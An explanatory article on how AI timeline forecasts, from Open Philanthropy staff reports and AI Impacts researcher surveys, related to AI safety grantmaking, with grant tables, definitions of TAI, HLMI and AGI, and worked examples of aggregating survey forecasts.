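# AI timeline forecasting as an input to AI safety grantmaking

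## Funders, forecasts and the terms they used

AI timeline forecasting estimates how likely a given level of artificial intelligence is to exist by a given date. The most interested readers of these forecasts have included a small group of philanthropic funders who, from 2015 on, funded AI safety, which is research and policy work to prevent advanced AI systems from doing very large-scale harm. A funder who expects such systems in ten years has reason to spend differently from one who expects them in fifty, so some of these funders paid for forecasts as well as safety research. The largest, Open Philanthropy, had its own staff write several.

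Many of the resulting forecasts reached even odds only at dates decades away. This raises the questions of whether the forecasts changed which grants were made or how large they were, and whether the distant dates rested on evidence alone or were partly self-reinforcing. They could have been self-reinforcing if forecasters practised deference (adopting someone else's estimate without judging its grounds), if funders and research groups mostly chose people who already held the common view, or if forecasts that looked independent drew on the same few inputs.

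### The funders

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana. It became an independent organisation in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017), and was renamed Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. When announcing the new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) reported that Tuna and Moskovitz had given over $4 billion through the organisation across all causes, and that its work on AI safety began in 2015. Nearly all the grants and forecasts discussed here predate the change and carry the old name.

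Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy and led it for many years. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) announced a plan to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority that year, and large grants followed. *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology of the field, lists $30 million to OpenAI and $3.75 million to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2017, and a five-year, $55 million grant in 2019 that launched the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group. Because giving is this uneven, a yearly total depends heavily on whether it includes one very large grant.

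Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer and co-founder of Skype, was the other large individual funder through most of the period. By his own published figures, which again cover all causes, he gave $4.3 million in 2020 (*jaan tallinn's 2020 philanthropy overview*), $22 million in 2021 (*jaan tallinn's 2021 philanthropy overview*) and $23 million in 2022 (*jaan tallinn's 2022 philanthropy overview*). Most of the fivefold increase in 2021 probably came from a rise in the price of the cryptocurrency ether, not a change of mind about AI. Tallinn had pledged to give each year at least 20,000 times ether's lowest price that year, which came to $14.4 million for 2021 and $19.9 million for 2022. *Timeline of AI safety* also attributes most of the 2021 increase to the price of ether. Because a safety budget can grow several times over for reasons unrelated to AI timelines, growth in spending is weak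 evidence that a forecast had an effect.

Most of Tallinn's 2020 money went out through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which calls itself a "virtual fund". It started in 2019 with about $2 million that traced back to Tallinn. The fund gathers applications and has a changing group of assessors evaluate them, and donors then decide what to pay for. Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* describes the method behind this, known as the S-Process: assessors rank the projects, and each donor chooses which assessors to defer to and in what proportion. Deference about grants is thus an open and deliberate part of the machinery. (Deference about dates, which is harder to see, is another matter.)

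The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit in Boston, ran an early grant round that involved several of these donors. In July 2015 it chose 37 research teams to share about $7 million (Kumar, 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*). Elon Musk supplied most of the money as the first wave of a $10 million programme. Open Philanthropy recommended $1,186,000, roughly a sixth of the $7 million.

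The Long-Term Future Fund worked on a much smaller scale. It pools donations and has specialised in small, early and speculative projects, many of them by individuals. EA Funds, which houses it, reports more than 820 grants since 2017 totalling just under $35 million, or about $42,000 each, and some of that went to causes other than AI. Open Philanthropy committed more than that total to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in a single grant. The fund's managers recall that few others were making grants in AI safety when they started, and even a small first grant can determine whether a project exists. The fund is closing in 2026, and EA Funds has launched a successor that concentrates on AI.

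A further large donor, the FTX Future Fund, came and went within 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed.

The field was less plural than the number of funders suggests, because their money overlapped. Open Philanthropy contributed to the Future of Life Institute's first round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund mostly distributed Tallinn's money, and Moskovitz has since joined Tallinn as a donor to that fund's $63.64 million main round of 2026. The sums have also grown a great deal. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimates that in 2025 Coefficient Giving gave $400 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund $35 million and the Long-Term Future Fund $3 million. By that estimate, Coefficient Giving gave about ten times as much as the other two combined, so its staff's beliefs about AI timelines carry unusual weight.

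### Median dates and early tails

A timeline forecast is a probability distribution over the date by which a stated level of AI will exist. People usually quote it as a single year, which leaves out most of the information. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that at the end of 2020 two people each write down their probabilities for when the same kind of AI will exist.

| AI of the stated level exists by the end of | Forecast A | Forecast B |
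|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 3% | 12% |
| 2036 | 10% | 25% |
| 2050 | 50% | 50% |
| 2070 | 80% | 65% |
| 2100 | 92% | 80% |

The median date is the year by which a forecaster gives AI a 50% chance of arriving, and it is 2050 in both columns. The early tail is the probability that AI arrives well before the median. Forecast A gives a 10% chance of arrival within 16 years, by the end of 2036, and forecast B gives 25%. Reporting only "AI by 2050" would hide this difference.

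The two forecasters might differ because Forecaster A believes that several hard problems stand in the way and that hardly any of them will be solved before the late 2030s, while Forecaster B believes that nobody knows what is missing, so it might be found in almost any year. In its pure form, B's view implies a constant yearly chance *h* of arrival. A median 30 years away requires (1 − *h*)³⁰ = ½, so *h* is about 2.3%, and the chance of arrival within 16 years is 1 − (½)^(16/30), or about 31%. A 25% estimate from someone with a 2050 median is therefore a little below what this kind of ignorance would give, and isn't alarmist. Forecaster A, by contrast, needs a positive reason to think that arrival is much less likely in the next 15 years or so than in the 15 after that.

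The gap between A's and B's probabilities for 2036 matters more to a funder than their shared median. A project that helps only if AI arrives by 2036 is worth two and a half times as much under B as under A, other things equal. If forecaster A moved the median from 2050 to 2065 but left the 10% probability for 2036 unchanged, the funder would learn nothing useful about that project. Karnofsky's 2016 statement gave a probability of at least 10% within 20 years and no median.

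### What TAI, HLMI and AGI mean

A probability also needs an event. The forecasts that funders paid for, wrote or read use different events, under names that sound alike.

Transformative AI (TAI) is Open Philanthropy's own term. Karnofsky defined it roughly as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this leaves a lot of room for judgement, he added a more detailed definition that AI can meet in any of three ways. First, it can do everything that human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that comes to drive such a transition. Second, it can do the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs, or earned over half of its wages, at about the cost of employing people. Third, it drives such a transition itself, as with surveillance or autonomous weapons advanced enough to remake a society.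 Karnofsky noted that neither definition strictly implies the other.

High-level machine intelligence, or HLMI, is a term from surveys of researchers that has had two meanings. Karnofsky reports that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, in their 2014 survey, used it to mean a system that could match an ordinary worker in most professions. Later surveys by AI Impacts, a small research project on the future of AI, used a stricter definition, under which unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

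Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the term people use most loosely. In his semi-informative priors report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson defined it as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost. The word "cognitive" excludes tasks that need a body.

TAI, AGI and HLMI could arrive decades apart. In a hypothetical example, AI systems in 2035 read the scientific literature, propose hypotheses and design experiments well enough to speed up technology as much as the Industrial Revolution did (Karnofsky gives a similar case). This is TAI, but it is neither AGI nor HLMI, because the systems are still bad at running a school or settling a contract dispute, and they can't lay pipe. In 2045, programs can do virtually any cognitive task at the price of human labor, so AGI has arrived. Nurses, plumbers and fruit pickers still have their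 jobs because robots remain clumsy or expensive. Machines don't beat people at every task until 2060, when they meet AI Impacts' definition of HLMI. They meet Müller and Bostrom's weaker definition sometime before that, depending on how many professions count as "most". Three forecasters who predicted TAI in 2035, AGI in 2045 and HLMI in 2060 would all have been right, but someone comparing only their dates would think they disagreed by up to 25 years.

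Karnofsky meant TAI to be mostly less restrictive than AGI or HLMI. A system that qualified as either would likely qualify as TAI too, while TAI could also come from machines that outperform people in only a few domains. On that reading, a survey's date for HLMI is roughly the latest date for TAI, and its probability of HLMI by a given year is roughly the minimum probability of TAI by that year.

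The rough definition of TAI is based on what AI has brought about, whereas the HLMI definitions are based on what machines can do. A capable technology may take years to spread through an economy, so machines could reach HLMI some time before the transition that counts as TAI.

The older forecasts predate a shift towards earlier dates. *Timeline of AI safety* records that people gave short timelines a higher probability after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Open Philanthropy's *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff* notes that rapid progress had led many experts to think transformative AI might come sooner than they had expected.

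### Forecasts that funders commission, write or read

How a funder obtains a forecast affects what the forecast can show about influence. A funder can commission one by paying an outside group to produce it. The funder chooses the group and has a say in the question, but the group decides the answer. For example, AI Impacts won a grant in the Future of Life Institute's 2015 round, and Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, estimated that this and a smaller grant would fund a part-time researcher until September 2016.

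Open Philanthropy's staff also wrote forecasts, and its list of key staff writings includes the two that matter most. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report estimates how much computation it might take to train a transformative system, and when somebody could afford it. Davidson's 2021 report sets the technical questions aside and reasons from the history of other technologies. Open Philanthropy says on the same page that it has no "institutional view" on AI and that its programme staff often disagree. A median in a staff report is therefore one employee's considered estimate, and showing that the people approving grants acted on it requires separate evidence. Those people were not far removed from the forecasting, though, since the page lists Cotra as a senior program officer, which is a grantmaking post.

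Funders also read forecasts made by others. In 2016, Karnofsky cited the Müller and Bostrom survey, in particular its "TOP100" group of researchers. Respondents gave the years by which they thought HLMI had a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of existing. Karnofsky used the 10% year, for which the median answer was 2024 and the mean 2034, both within the 20 years his own forecast covered. (The median here is the middle respondent's answer, not the median date of one person's distribution. Survey reports often contain both.) Because he took HLMI to be mostly a stricter standard than TAI, the survey supported his own figure of at least 10%.

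Karnofsky didn't trust the surveys much. He thought the respondents had answered more or less off the cuff. Their dates could be too early, because people who agree to answer such questions may be unusually enthusiastic about the technology, or too late, because they may have overlooked how fast money and researchers were flowing into the field. He wrote that he put much more weight on detailed discussions with a few technical advisers. He added that a much later 10% year in the surveys would have made him think about the issue quite differently, so even a forecast that he had only read, and half discounted, might have changed the decision.

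## What funders paid for: AI Impacts, Epoch and in-house research

### AI Impacts

Katja Grace and Paul Christiano founded AI Impacts in 2014. It is based at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, which receives grants on its behalf. AI Impacts listed four full-time staff in October 2023.

AI Impacts' researchers mostly write web articles, each about one question or body of evidence on the future of AI. The author sets out what is known, tries to reach a reasonable view, and revises the article as readers disagree. The organization hoped that clearer views would help people estimate the social returns to AI investment, find neglected research areas and make better policy. The arrival date of advanced AI was only one of its subjects, but its surveys of machine learning researchers, which are largely about dates, became its best-known work. Nearly all its grants were for general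 support, so its income was more than the amount spent on timelines.

AI Impacts' first grants were small. The Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford University, gave it $8,700 to last until September 2015, and the Future of Life Institute's 2015 round added $49,310 for the year after that. Grace expected the money to cover the part-time researcher, workshops and the website. According to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant*, the call for proposals had also invited new centres for policy and forecasting, so the round's organisers already saw forecasting as part of AI safety. If Open Philanthropy's share of the round is spread evenly over the winners, it supplied a little over $8,000 of AI Impacts' $49,310.

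Open Philanthropy made its first direct grant to AI Impacts in December 2016 (Good Ventures, *AI Impacts — General Support*, 2016). The grant was smaller than the Future of Life Institute's. Open Philanthropy later made five more, and it lists all six with their amounts.

| Awarded | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | $32,000 | General support |
| June 2018 | $100,000 over two years | General support |
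| November 2020 | $50,000 | General support |
| June 2022 | $364,893 | General support |
| 2023 | $345,000 | Expert survey on progress in AI |
| 2023 | $620,000 over two years | General support |
| **Total** | **$1,511,893** | |

The survey figure reflects Open Philanthropy's March 2024 revision of the amount. Only $182,000 of the total, or 12%, came before 2022. Between the first and fourth grants, Open Philanthropy paid AI Impacts about $33,000 a year, which would not cover one full-time researcher in Berkeley.

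The Survival and Flourishing Fund was the more generous backer in those years. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's record of its recommendations has AI Impacts in six rounds:

| Round | Amount | Donors |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2019 | $70,000 | The fund's own account |
| First half of 2020 | $60,000 | Tallinn $40,000, Jed McCaleb $20,000 |
| First half of 2021 | $303,000 | Tallinn $221,000, McCaleb $82,000 |
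| Second half of 2022 | $546,000 | Tallinn |
| Second half of 2023 | $341,000 | Future of Life Institute $162,000, Tallinn $179,000 |
| 2026 | $351,000 | Tallinn $112,000, Dustin Moskovitz $239,000 |
| **Total** | **$1,671,000** | |

By the end of 2021 these donors had given $433,000, well over twice Open Philanthropy's $182,000. (McCaleb is a programmer who made his money in cryptocurrency.) The two funders' totals are now close, though both include money from Moskovitz.

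Other funders gave smaller amounts. The Long-Term Future Fund's *September 2020* (2020), a list of that round's grants, includes $75,000 for AI Impacts, 50% more than Open Philanthropy gave it that year. This was a serious commitment for the fund, whose *May 2021* (2021) gives its total spending in 2020 as $1.4 million. The field was also small enough that Asya Bergal, who chaired the fund by the spring of 2021, is on AI Impacts' list of past contributors. The wiki of the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, also lists $250,000 from the FTX Future Fund, but this figure is less certain because other versions of the page omit it.

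In March 2022 Grace began what she called a serious hiring round and published her case for the work. According to a summary of her post on Longterm Wiki, an online database, she thought understanding the situation was worth more at the margin than technical safety research or governance work. She added that a finding that AI risk is mild would also be valuable, because people could then turn to other problems. By this argument, even excellent evidence achieves little unless funders and researchers are prepared to change their plans in response.

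Judging by the timing, funders responded to the hiring round. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund together gave AI Impacts $911,000 in 2022, more than it had received from all the sources above in the previous seven years. The expansion doesn't seem to have lasted. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended nothing for AI Impacts in 2024 or 2025, and AI Impacts now lists all four of its 2023 full-time staff as past contributors.

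### Small grants beside large ones

Open Philanthropy's early grants to AI Impacts look negligible next to its other AI grants. The $30 million it gave OpenAI in 2017 was more than 900 times the $32,000 it gave AI Impacts in December 2016. More ordinary grants from 2020 make a fairer comparison. In May, Open Philanthropy (2020) committed about $2.3 million to PhD fellowships for ten machine learning researchers, 46 times what AI Impacts received that November. Longterm Wiki's *Ought — General Support (2020)* lists $1,593,333 for Ought, a nonprofit that studied how to split hard reasoning problems into small parts. That is 32 times the November grant to AI Impacts.

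The gap had narrowed by 2022, when Open Philanthropy awarded about $1.84 million for eleven students (*Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2022 Class*), roughly five times that June's grant to AI Impacts.

These ratios do show that AI Impacts was a small part of the budget. Until 2022 Open Philanthropy could have doubled or ended its support without affecting its other AI grants. It is also hard to believe that Open Philanthropy bought a forecast that suited it from AI Impacts in those years, since another donor was giving more.

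Most of the difference in grant size comes from headcount, so it doesn't show that Open Philanthropy thought forecasting unimportant. The 2020 fellowships paid for ten people over five years, or about $46,000 per person per year. At that rate, the $50,000 for AI Impacts would have paid for roughly one more fellow for one year. Research on timelines needs few people and little equipment, and a group with one or two researchers can't make good use of two million dollars.

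Open Philanthropy also funded another outside group working on such questions. In the same month as AI Impacts' $50,000 grant, it gave the Massachusetts Institute of Technology $550,688 for Neil Thompson's group to model trends in AI and computing and their effects. Longterm Wiki's copy of the grant record lists Luke Muehlhauser as the investigator, the staff member who examined the proposed grant.

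Open Philanthropy names Tom Davidson and Ajeya Cotra as the investigators for the $50,000 grant. (Longterm Wiki names Daniel Dewey for the 2018 grant.) Cotra's biological anchors report came out in 2020, and two reports by Davidson, including the one on semi-informative priors, came out in 2021. So they assessed an outside group's work on the future of AI at about the same time as they were writing Open Philanthropy's own forecasts. They were probably the best-qualified staff for the job, but they were also likely to judge the group partly by whether its work was useful to their own reports. This is a reason not to treat the in-house and outside research as fully separate.

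It is unclear how much Cotra had to do with the decision. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, she said that she had been at Open Philanthropy for more than six years before she made a grant, and that she first led one in late 2022, though she had taken part in some earlier conversations about grants. The simplest explanation consistent with both the interview and the page is that Davidson led the 2020 grant and Cotra helped. If so, her name on the page shows little more than that she was involved.

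### The worldview investigations

Open Philanthropy's own staff did its main work on timelines, in a programme they called "worldview investigations", so this work does not appear in its grants.

Holden Karnofsky explained the purpose of this research in a 2021 interview, *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*. Open Philanthropy was making very large decisions about money and people on the hypothesis that this could be the most important century in history, chiefly because AI might set off an explosion in economic growth and science. The reasoning behind this hypothesis was scattered across conversations, whiteboards and unpublished Google Docs. He thought it "very unhealthy" to bet so much on reasoning that wasn't rigorous and that sceptics couldn't examine and criticise. There was also too much of it to explain to somebody new in person. So the team wrote at length about the most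 important parts of what they believed.

Karnofsky's 2016 announcement and the $55 million grant for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology both came before any of the timeline reports. The reports could still have changed later decisions, since people sometimes stop believing an argument when they honestly try to write it down. But on this account, the reports were primarily meant to let others inspect an existing belief, so a report that landed close to what Karnofsky already thought is weaker evidence than one by somebody with no stake in the answer.

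Karnofsky also said that even a 0.1% chance of this being the most important century might justify a lot of Open Philanthropy's plans, but he wasn't sure, and he believed the chance was far higher. A funder who was certain that 0.1% was enough would have had little reason to spend years estimating the real number, so his doubt is part of the case for the programme.

Open Philanthropy's list of key staff writings includes five reports under AI timelines. Joe Carlsmith, who wrote one of them, was a research analyst there.

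| Report | Author | Year | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* | Carlsmith | 2020 | The brain's computing power, estimated by four methods |
| *Forecasting transformative AI with biological anchors* | Cotra | 2020 | How much computation it might take to train transformative AI, and when someone could afford it |
| *Semi-Informative Priors over AI Timelines* | Davidson | 2021 | What the history of other technologies suggests about the date |
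| *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* | Davidson | 2021 | Whether growth in rich countries could rise tenfold by 2100 |
| *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* | Davidson | 2023 | How long AI takes to go from automating 20% of cognitive tasks to automating all of them |

Only Cotra's report and the one on semi-informative priors are mainly about when the technology arrives. Cotra needed Carlsmith's estimate because she measured the difficulty of training an AI system partly against the brain. The growth report is about whether such AI would bring a transition on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, which Open Philanthropy's rough definition of transformative AI requires. Rich economies have grown by about 2% a year since 1900, a rate at which they double in 35 years, and at ten times that rate they would double in less than four. The takeoff report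 is about how much time society would have between AI that is very useful and AI that can do every cognitive job.

Carlsmith also wrote about whether highly intelligent systems might seek power over people, in *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, which the same list dates to 2023. A timeline forecast justifies funding safety work only if the funder also has some reason to expect that the systems will be dangerous, and that reason had been just as informal.

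The reports took a lot of time. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that for questions like timelines, some months of work were usually enough for her to have a reasonable answer to a very wide range of intelligent criticism. She wanted to know what people both more and less worried than she was would say, and to be able to keep up a long conversation with either. Much of the early testing was internal. She said that she and Karnofsky, her manager, argued a lot about the substance. He wanted replies to the ten best counterarguments, and then replies to the replies. In the 2021 interview he said the whole project was about two years old and called it an enormous amount of work. Four of the five timeline reports were out by the end of that year.

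Outside review is easiest to see in the growth report. Davidson had economists comment on it, and an appendix links to their reviews and to his exchanges with several who were sceptical. Readers can therefore judge the objections without relying on Davidson's summary, something Karnofsky had said was missing. For the biological anchors report, Open Philanthropy links to commentary by outside AI researchers and to a 2022 post by Cotra on how some of her predictions had changed. Open Philanthropy later ran an essay competition, the AI Worldviews Contest, for arguments that might change its views.

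All this made the reasoning much easier to check than it would have been in a Google Doc, though mainly for people with a lot of time. Karnofsky admired the reports but conceded that many of them were dense and technical, that an interested layperson would struggle with them, and that it was hard to see how they fitted together. This was part of why he wrote his 2021 blog series, *Most important century*. A donor or new employee was more likely to read his summary than the reports, so accepting a date still involved a good deal of deference, although the argument they deferred to was now published.

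The programme also depended heavily on Karnofsky's leadership. Cotra thought that under different leadership Open Philanthropy would probably have paid a group such as the Future of Humanity Institute to do AI strategy research, rather than going so deeply into it itself. She called her position rather strange because she had spent her first six or seven years at a grantmaking organisation doing research. When Karnofsky left, around the time she moved into grantmaking, the remaining leaders had less background in AI and less time to argue with her.

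Grant totals understate what Open Philanthropy spent on forecasts because a grants database doesn't include staff salaries. Using invented but plausible figures, three researchers at $200,000 a year each would have cost $1.2 million over two years, more than six times what AI Impacts had received from Open Philanthropy by the end of 2021.

### From forecasts to standing measurement

In June 2022, the month of its fourth grant to AI Impacts, Open Philanthropy made its first to Epoch, a new research organisation that collects data on trends in machine learning. Open Philanthropy's *Epoch — General Support (2022)* (2022) was worth $1,960,000, more than all six grants to AI Impacts put together. Others followed:

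| Awarded | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | $1,960,000 | General support |
| February 2023 | $188,558 | "Worldview investigations" related to AI |
| April 2023 | $6,922,565 | General support |
| February 2025 | $4,132,488 over two years | General support |
| March 2025 | About $70,000 | Improvements to FrontierMath, Epoch's mathematics benchmark |
| **Total** | **About $13.3 million** | |

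Longterm Wiki's *Pilot for new benchmark by Epoch AI* gives the dates of the two smaller grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's record also lists $600,000 from Tallinn in 2024, and another $104,000 from him and $542,000 from Moskovitz in 2026.

Open Philanthropy gave the $188,558 grant the same name as its in-house programme, so by early 2023 it was paying an outside group for some of the kind of work that Cotra, Davidson and Carlsmith had been doing as employees. The much larger general grants had a slightly different purpose. In 2022 Open Philanthropy described Epoch as investigating trends in machine learning and forecasting the development of transformative AI. Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* (2025) describes Epoch's research as a way "to better understand the pace of progress in AI" and to help forecast advanced AI and its economic impacts, which suggests that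 the trend data had become a product in its own right alongside the forecasts.

A forecast with a median of 2050 can't be shown right or wrong for a long time, and the report goes out of date in the meantime. Measurements taken every few months of how much computation the largest training runs use, or how many problems the newest models can solve, can be checked immediately and stay current for as long as somebody pays for the updates. But to get a date from a trend, a forecaster still has to decide how far it will continue and what level corresponds to AI that could transform an economy. People can disagree about both as widely as they did about biological anchors.

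Tallinn, by contrast, funded forecasting in the older sense, with dates and detailed scenarios. Through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, he gave the AI Futures Project $505,000 in 2024, $1,535,000 in 2025 and $1,305,000 in 2026. The 2025 grant came with a pledge of another $500,000 if the project raised matching funds. The three grants total $3.3 million, about twice what AI Impacts has received through the same fund since 2019. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, is a past contributor to AI Impacts and is best known for expecting advanced AI soon, so not all the money for forecasting has gone to people whose median forecasts are far off. Tallinn also gave $750,000 in 2025 to Metaculus, a forecasting website, and about $1.6 million over 2022 and 2023 to Manifold Markets, a prediction market, though users of both forecast many things besides AI.

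After taking over Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants in late 2023, Cotra ran a call for proposals that was the organization's largest single effort to learn how fast AI was advancing. She wanted benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for AI agents. Unlike chatbots, which only answer, agents carry out tasks over many steps, for instance by operating a computer. Nobody knew then how quickly they would improve, and Cotra hoped for early warning if agents became very capable.

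Cotra said this was by far the narrowest and most deeply justified call for technical safety research that Open Philanthropy had issued. It described the properties of a very good benchmark and gave examples of good and less good ones, and the application form asked for the details needed to judge whether a proposed benchmark would be informative. The main message to applicants was to make their tasks much more realistic and much harder. Cotra thought that even people who believed their tasks were hard enough were probably wrong. She said the call led to $25 million in grants. A companion call for other evidence of AI's effects on the world, from randomised trials to surveys, led to another $2–3 million. It covered what benchmarks leave out, since a system can do well on a test and still be of little help to people at work.

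Cotra acknowledged the case against working this way. A programme officer can spend months forming a view about a line of research while making few grants, then find reasonable people on both sides and decide to fund a range of approaches anyway. It would be quicker to fund a range from the start and rely on advisers. She said a critic could argue that, with less effort per grant, she might have funded twice the volume across ten areas. She replied that studying the research first changes the details of decisions in ways that can matter a great deal, and that it let her work with researchers on the best version of an idea instead of choosing from what they sent in. She admitted that she might not be great at defending this, and that the broader approach "was not a wild success" when she tried it largely alone.

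The objection is weaker for the benchmarks than for most grants. If Cotra had spread the same money over ten kinds of safety research, Open Philanthropy would have learned little about how soon any of it would be needed. Open Philanthropy's grants to AI Impacts, Thompson's group and Epoch, together with the two calls, come to about $43 million, of which less than $750,000 predates June 2022. Most of the surveys and reports that put the median decades away date from before then, when Open Philanthropy was spending very little on outside evidence about the pace of AI.

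## Surveys of machine learning researchers

Researchers were answering surveys about when advanced AI would arrive long before grantmakers used their answers. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues trace these surveys back to 1972, when Donald Michie polled people at a lecture series in London. Most of them thought that something like human-level machine intelligence would take at least 50 years, and they were right. Later surveys asked for probabilities as well as dates. Open Philanthropy had results from one of these when it made AI a priority in 2016, and AI Impacts has run four more since then.

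### Müller and Bostrom's survey

In 2012 and 2013 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked several groups for the years by which they thought HLMI, in the weaker sense, would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. One group, the "TOP100", was the 100 most cited authors in AI. The others were members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence and people who had attended conferences on the theory of AI or on AGI. The groups' combined answers gave a 50% chance by around 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075 (Müller and Bostrom 2016, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*).

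The pooled figure depends a lot on who was keen to answer. Toby Walsh, who ran his own survey, noted in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) that only 29 of this survey's 170 respondents came from the TOP100. The largest group, with 72, came from conferences on AGI, whose attendees specialise in building general intelligence. They were the most eager to take part and typically gave earlier dates, with a median 50% year of 2040, against 2050 for the TOP100.

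Karnofsky avoided that problem by using only the TOP100 group, but this left him with 29 respondents, and nobody knows what the other 71 researchers would have said. Müller and Bostrom also asked for dates in only one way, so they could not measure how much the answers depended on the wording. AI Impacts later tested this and found a very large effect.

### How three answers become a curve

AI Impacts calls its survey series the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. In 2016 it invited authors from two leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. Since 2023 it has also invited authors from three more conferences, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and a journal, JMLR. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the team emails every author whose address it can find, describes the subject only as something like "the future of AI progress", pays participants about $50 and sends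 many reminders. In 2022, 8–9% of the people invited responded to the first emails, and the reminders roughly doubled that share.

The survey takes about a quarter of an hour. To fit in more questions, AI Impacts shows most of them to a random 5–50% of respondents. It also assigns each person at random to one of two question forms, which that person then keeps throughout:

- **Fixed probabilities:** in how many years will there be a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of HLMI?
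- **Fixed years:** how likely is HLMI within each of three periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years?

Each form produces three pairs of a year and a probability. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes how the analyst then fits a continuous probability distribution to each person's answers and combines the distributions.

Take an invented respondent, Maria, who gets the fixed-probabilities form and answers 10, 30 and 70 years. Three points leave most years blank, so the analyst looks for a smooth curve that passes as close to them as possible. AI Impacts has used the gamma distribution, a family of curves that start at zero, rise, and level off towards 100%. For Maria, a good fit is

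P(HLMI within *t* years) = 1 − (1 + *t*/18) · e^(−*t*/18).

The gamma curve gives 10.7% at 10 years, 49.6% at 30 and 90.0% at 70, which is very close to what Maria wrote. It also gives numbers she never stated, such as a little over 30% at 20 years, which reflects both her opinion and the shape of gamma curves.

To combine the respondents' forecasts, the analyst averages their probabilities for each year. Suppose the only other respondents are Ahmed, who expects HLMI much sooner than Maria, with a median of about 10 years, and Chen, who expects it much later, with a median of about 100 years. Both have curves of the same shape as Maria's.

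| Years from now | Ahmed | Maria | Chen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 26% | 4% | under 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 50% | 11% | 1% | 21% |
| 30 | 96% | 50% | 9% | 52% |
| 70 | 100% | 90% | 33% | 74% |

The average reaches 50% after about 28 years, which is close to Maria's own median and is the "median date" that would appear in a headline. The average reaches 10% after only six years, compared with ten for Maria, almost entirely because of Ahmed. Researchers disagree widely, so the early tail of the combined forecast mostly reflects the minority who expect HLMI soon. A funder who cares about the early tail is therefore relying on fewer people than the number of respondents suggests.

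Adamczewski notes that both steps involve judgement calls. An analyst could choose another family of curves, or use the median probability for each year instead of the mean. AI Impacts published his reanalysis of the 2023 data with open-source code, so anyone can try other choices.

### The four AI Impacts surveys

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace et al., 2017) reports the first survey, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart et al.) reports the third. The fourth took place in December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish the results until September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. A Hungarian press account, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), gives the main figures. All four surveys use HLMI in its stricter sense. "Full automation of labour" means that machines could do every occupation better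 and more cheaply than human workers, whether or not employers had adopted them.

| Fielded | Invited | Respondents | 50% year, HLMI | 50% year, full automation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,634 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | About 4,270 | 738 | About 2060 | 2164 | About 104 |
| 2023 | About 20,000 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 19,874 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

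Some accounts give the 2022 HLMI date as 2059 and others as 2060. The response rate fell from 21% in 2016 to 10% in December 2024. The last survey drew 2,052 replies, and the team then removed people it had invited by mistake.

The median forecast date for HLMI barely changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. It then moved 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey and another five years earlier in the next one. Researchers placed HLMI 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away at the end of 2024. OpenAI released ChatGPT during the 14 months between the second and third surveys, a period AI Impacts reasonably called "eventful".

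Some of the 13-year drop could have come from the change in who was invited, because AI Impacts expanded its survey from two venues to six in 2023. That change can't explain the further five-year drop, since the December 2024 survey drew on the same six venues.

The year by which HLMI had a 10% chance moved much less than the median. The 2016 aggregate gave HLMI a 10% chance within nine years, by 2025, and the 2023 aggregate gave it a 10% chance by 2027. That year moved two years later, while the median moved 14 years earlier. The TOP100's 10% year was 2024. HLMI did not arrive by 2024 or 2025, but this counts only slightly against the earlier forecasts, because they gave it a 90% chance of not arriving by then.

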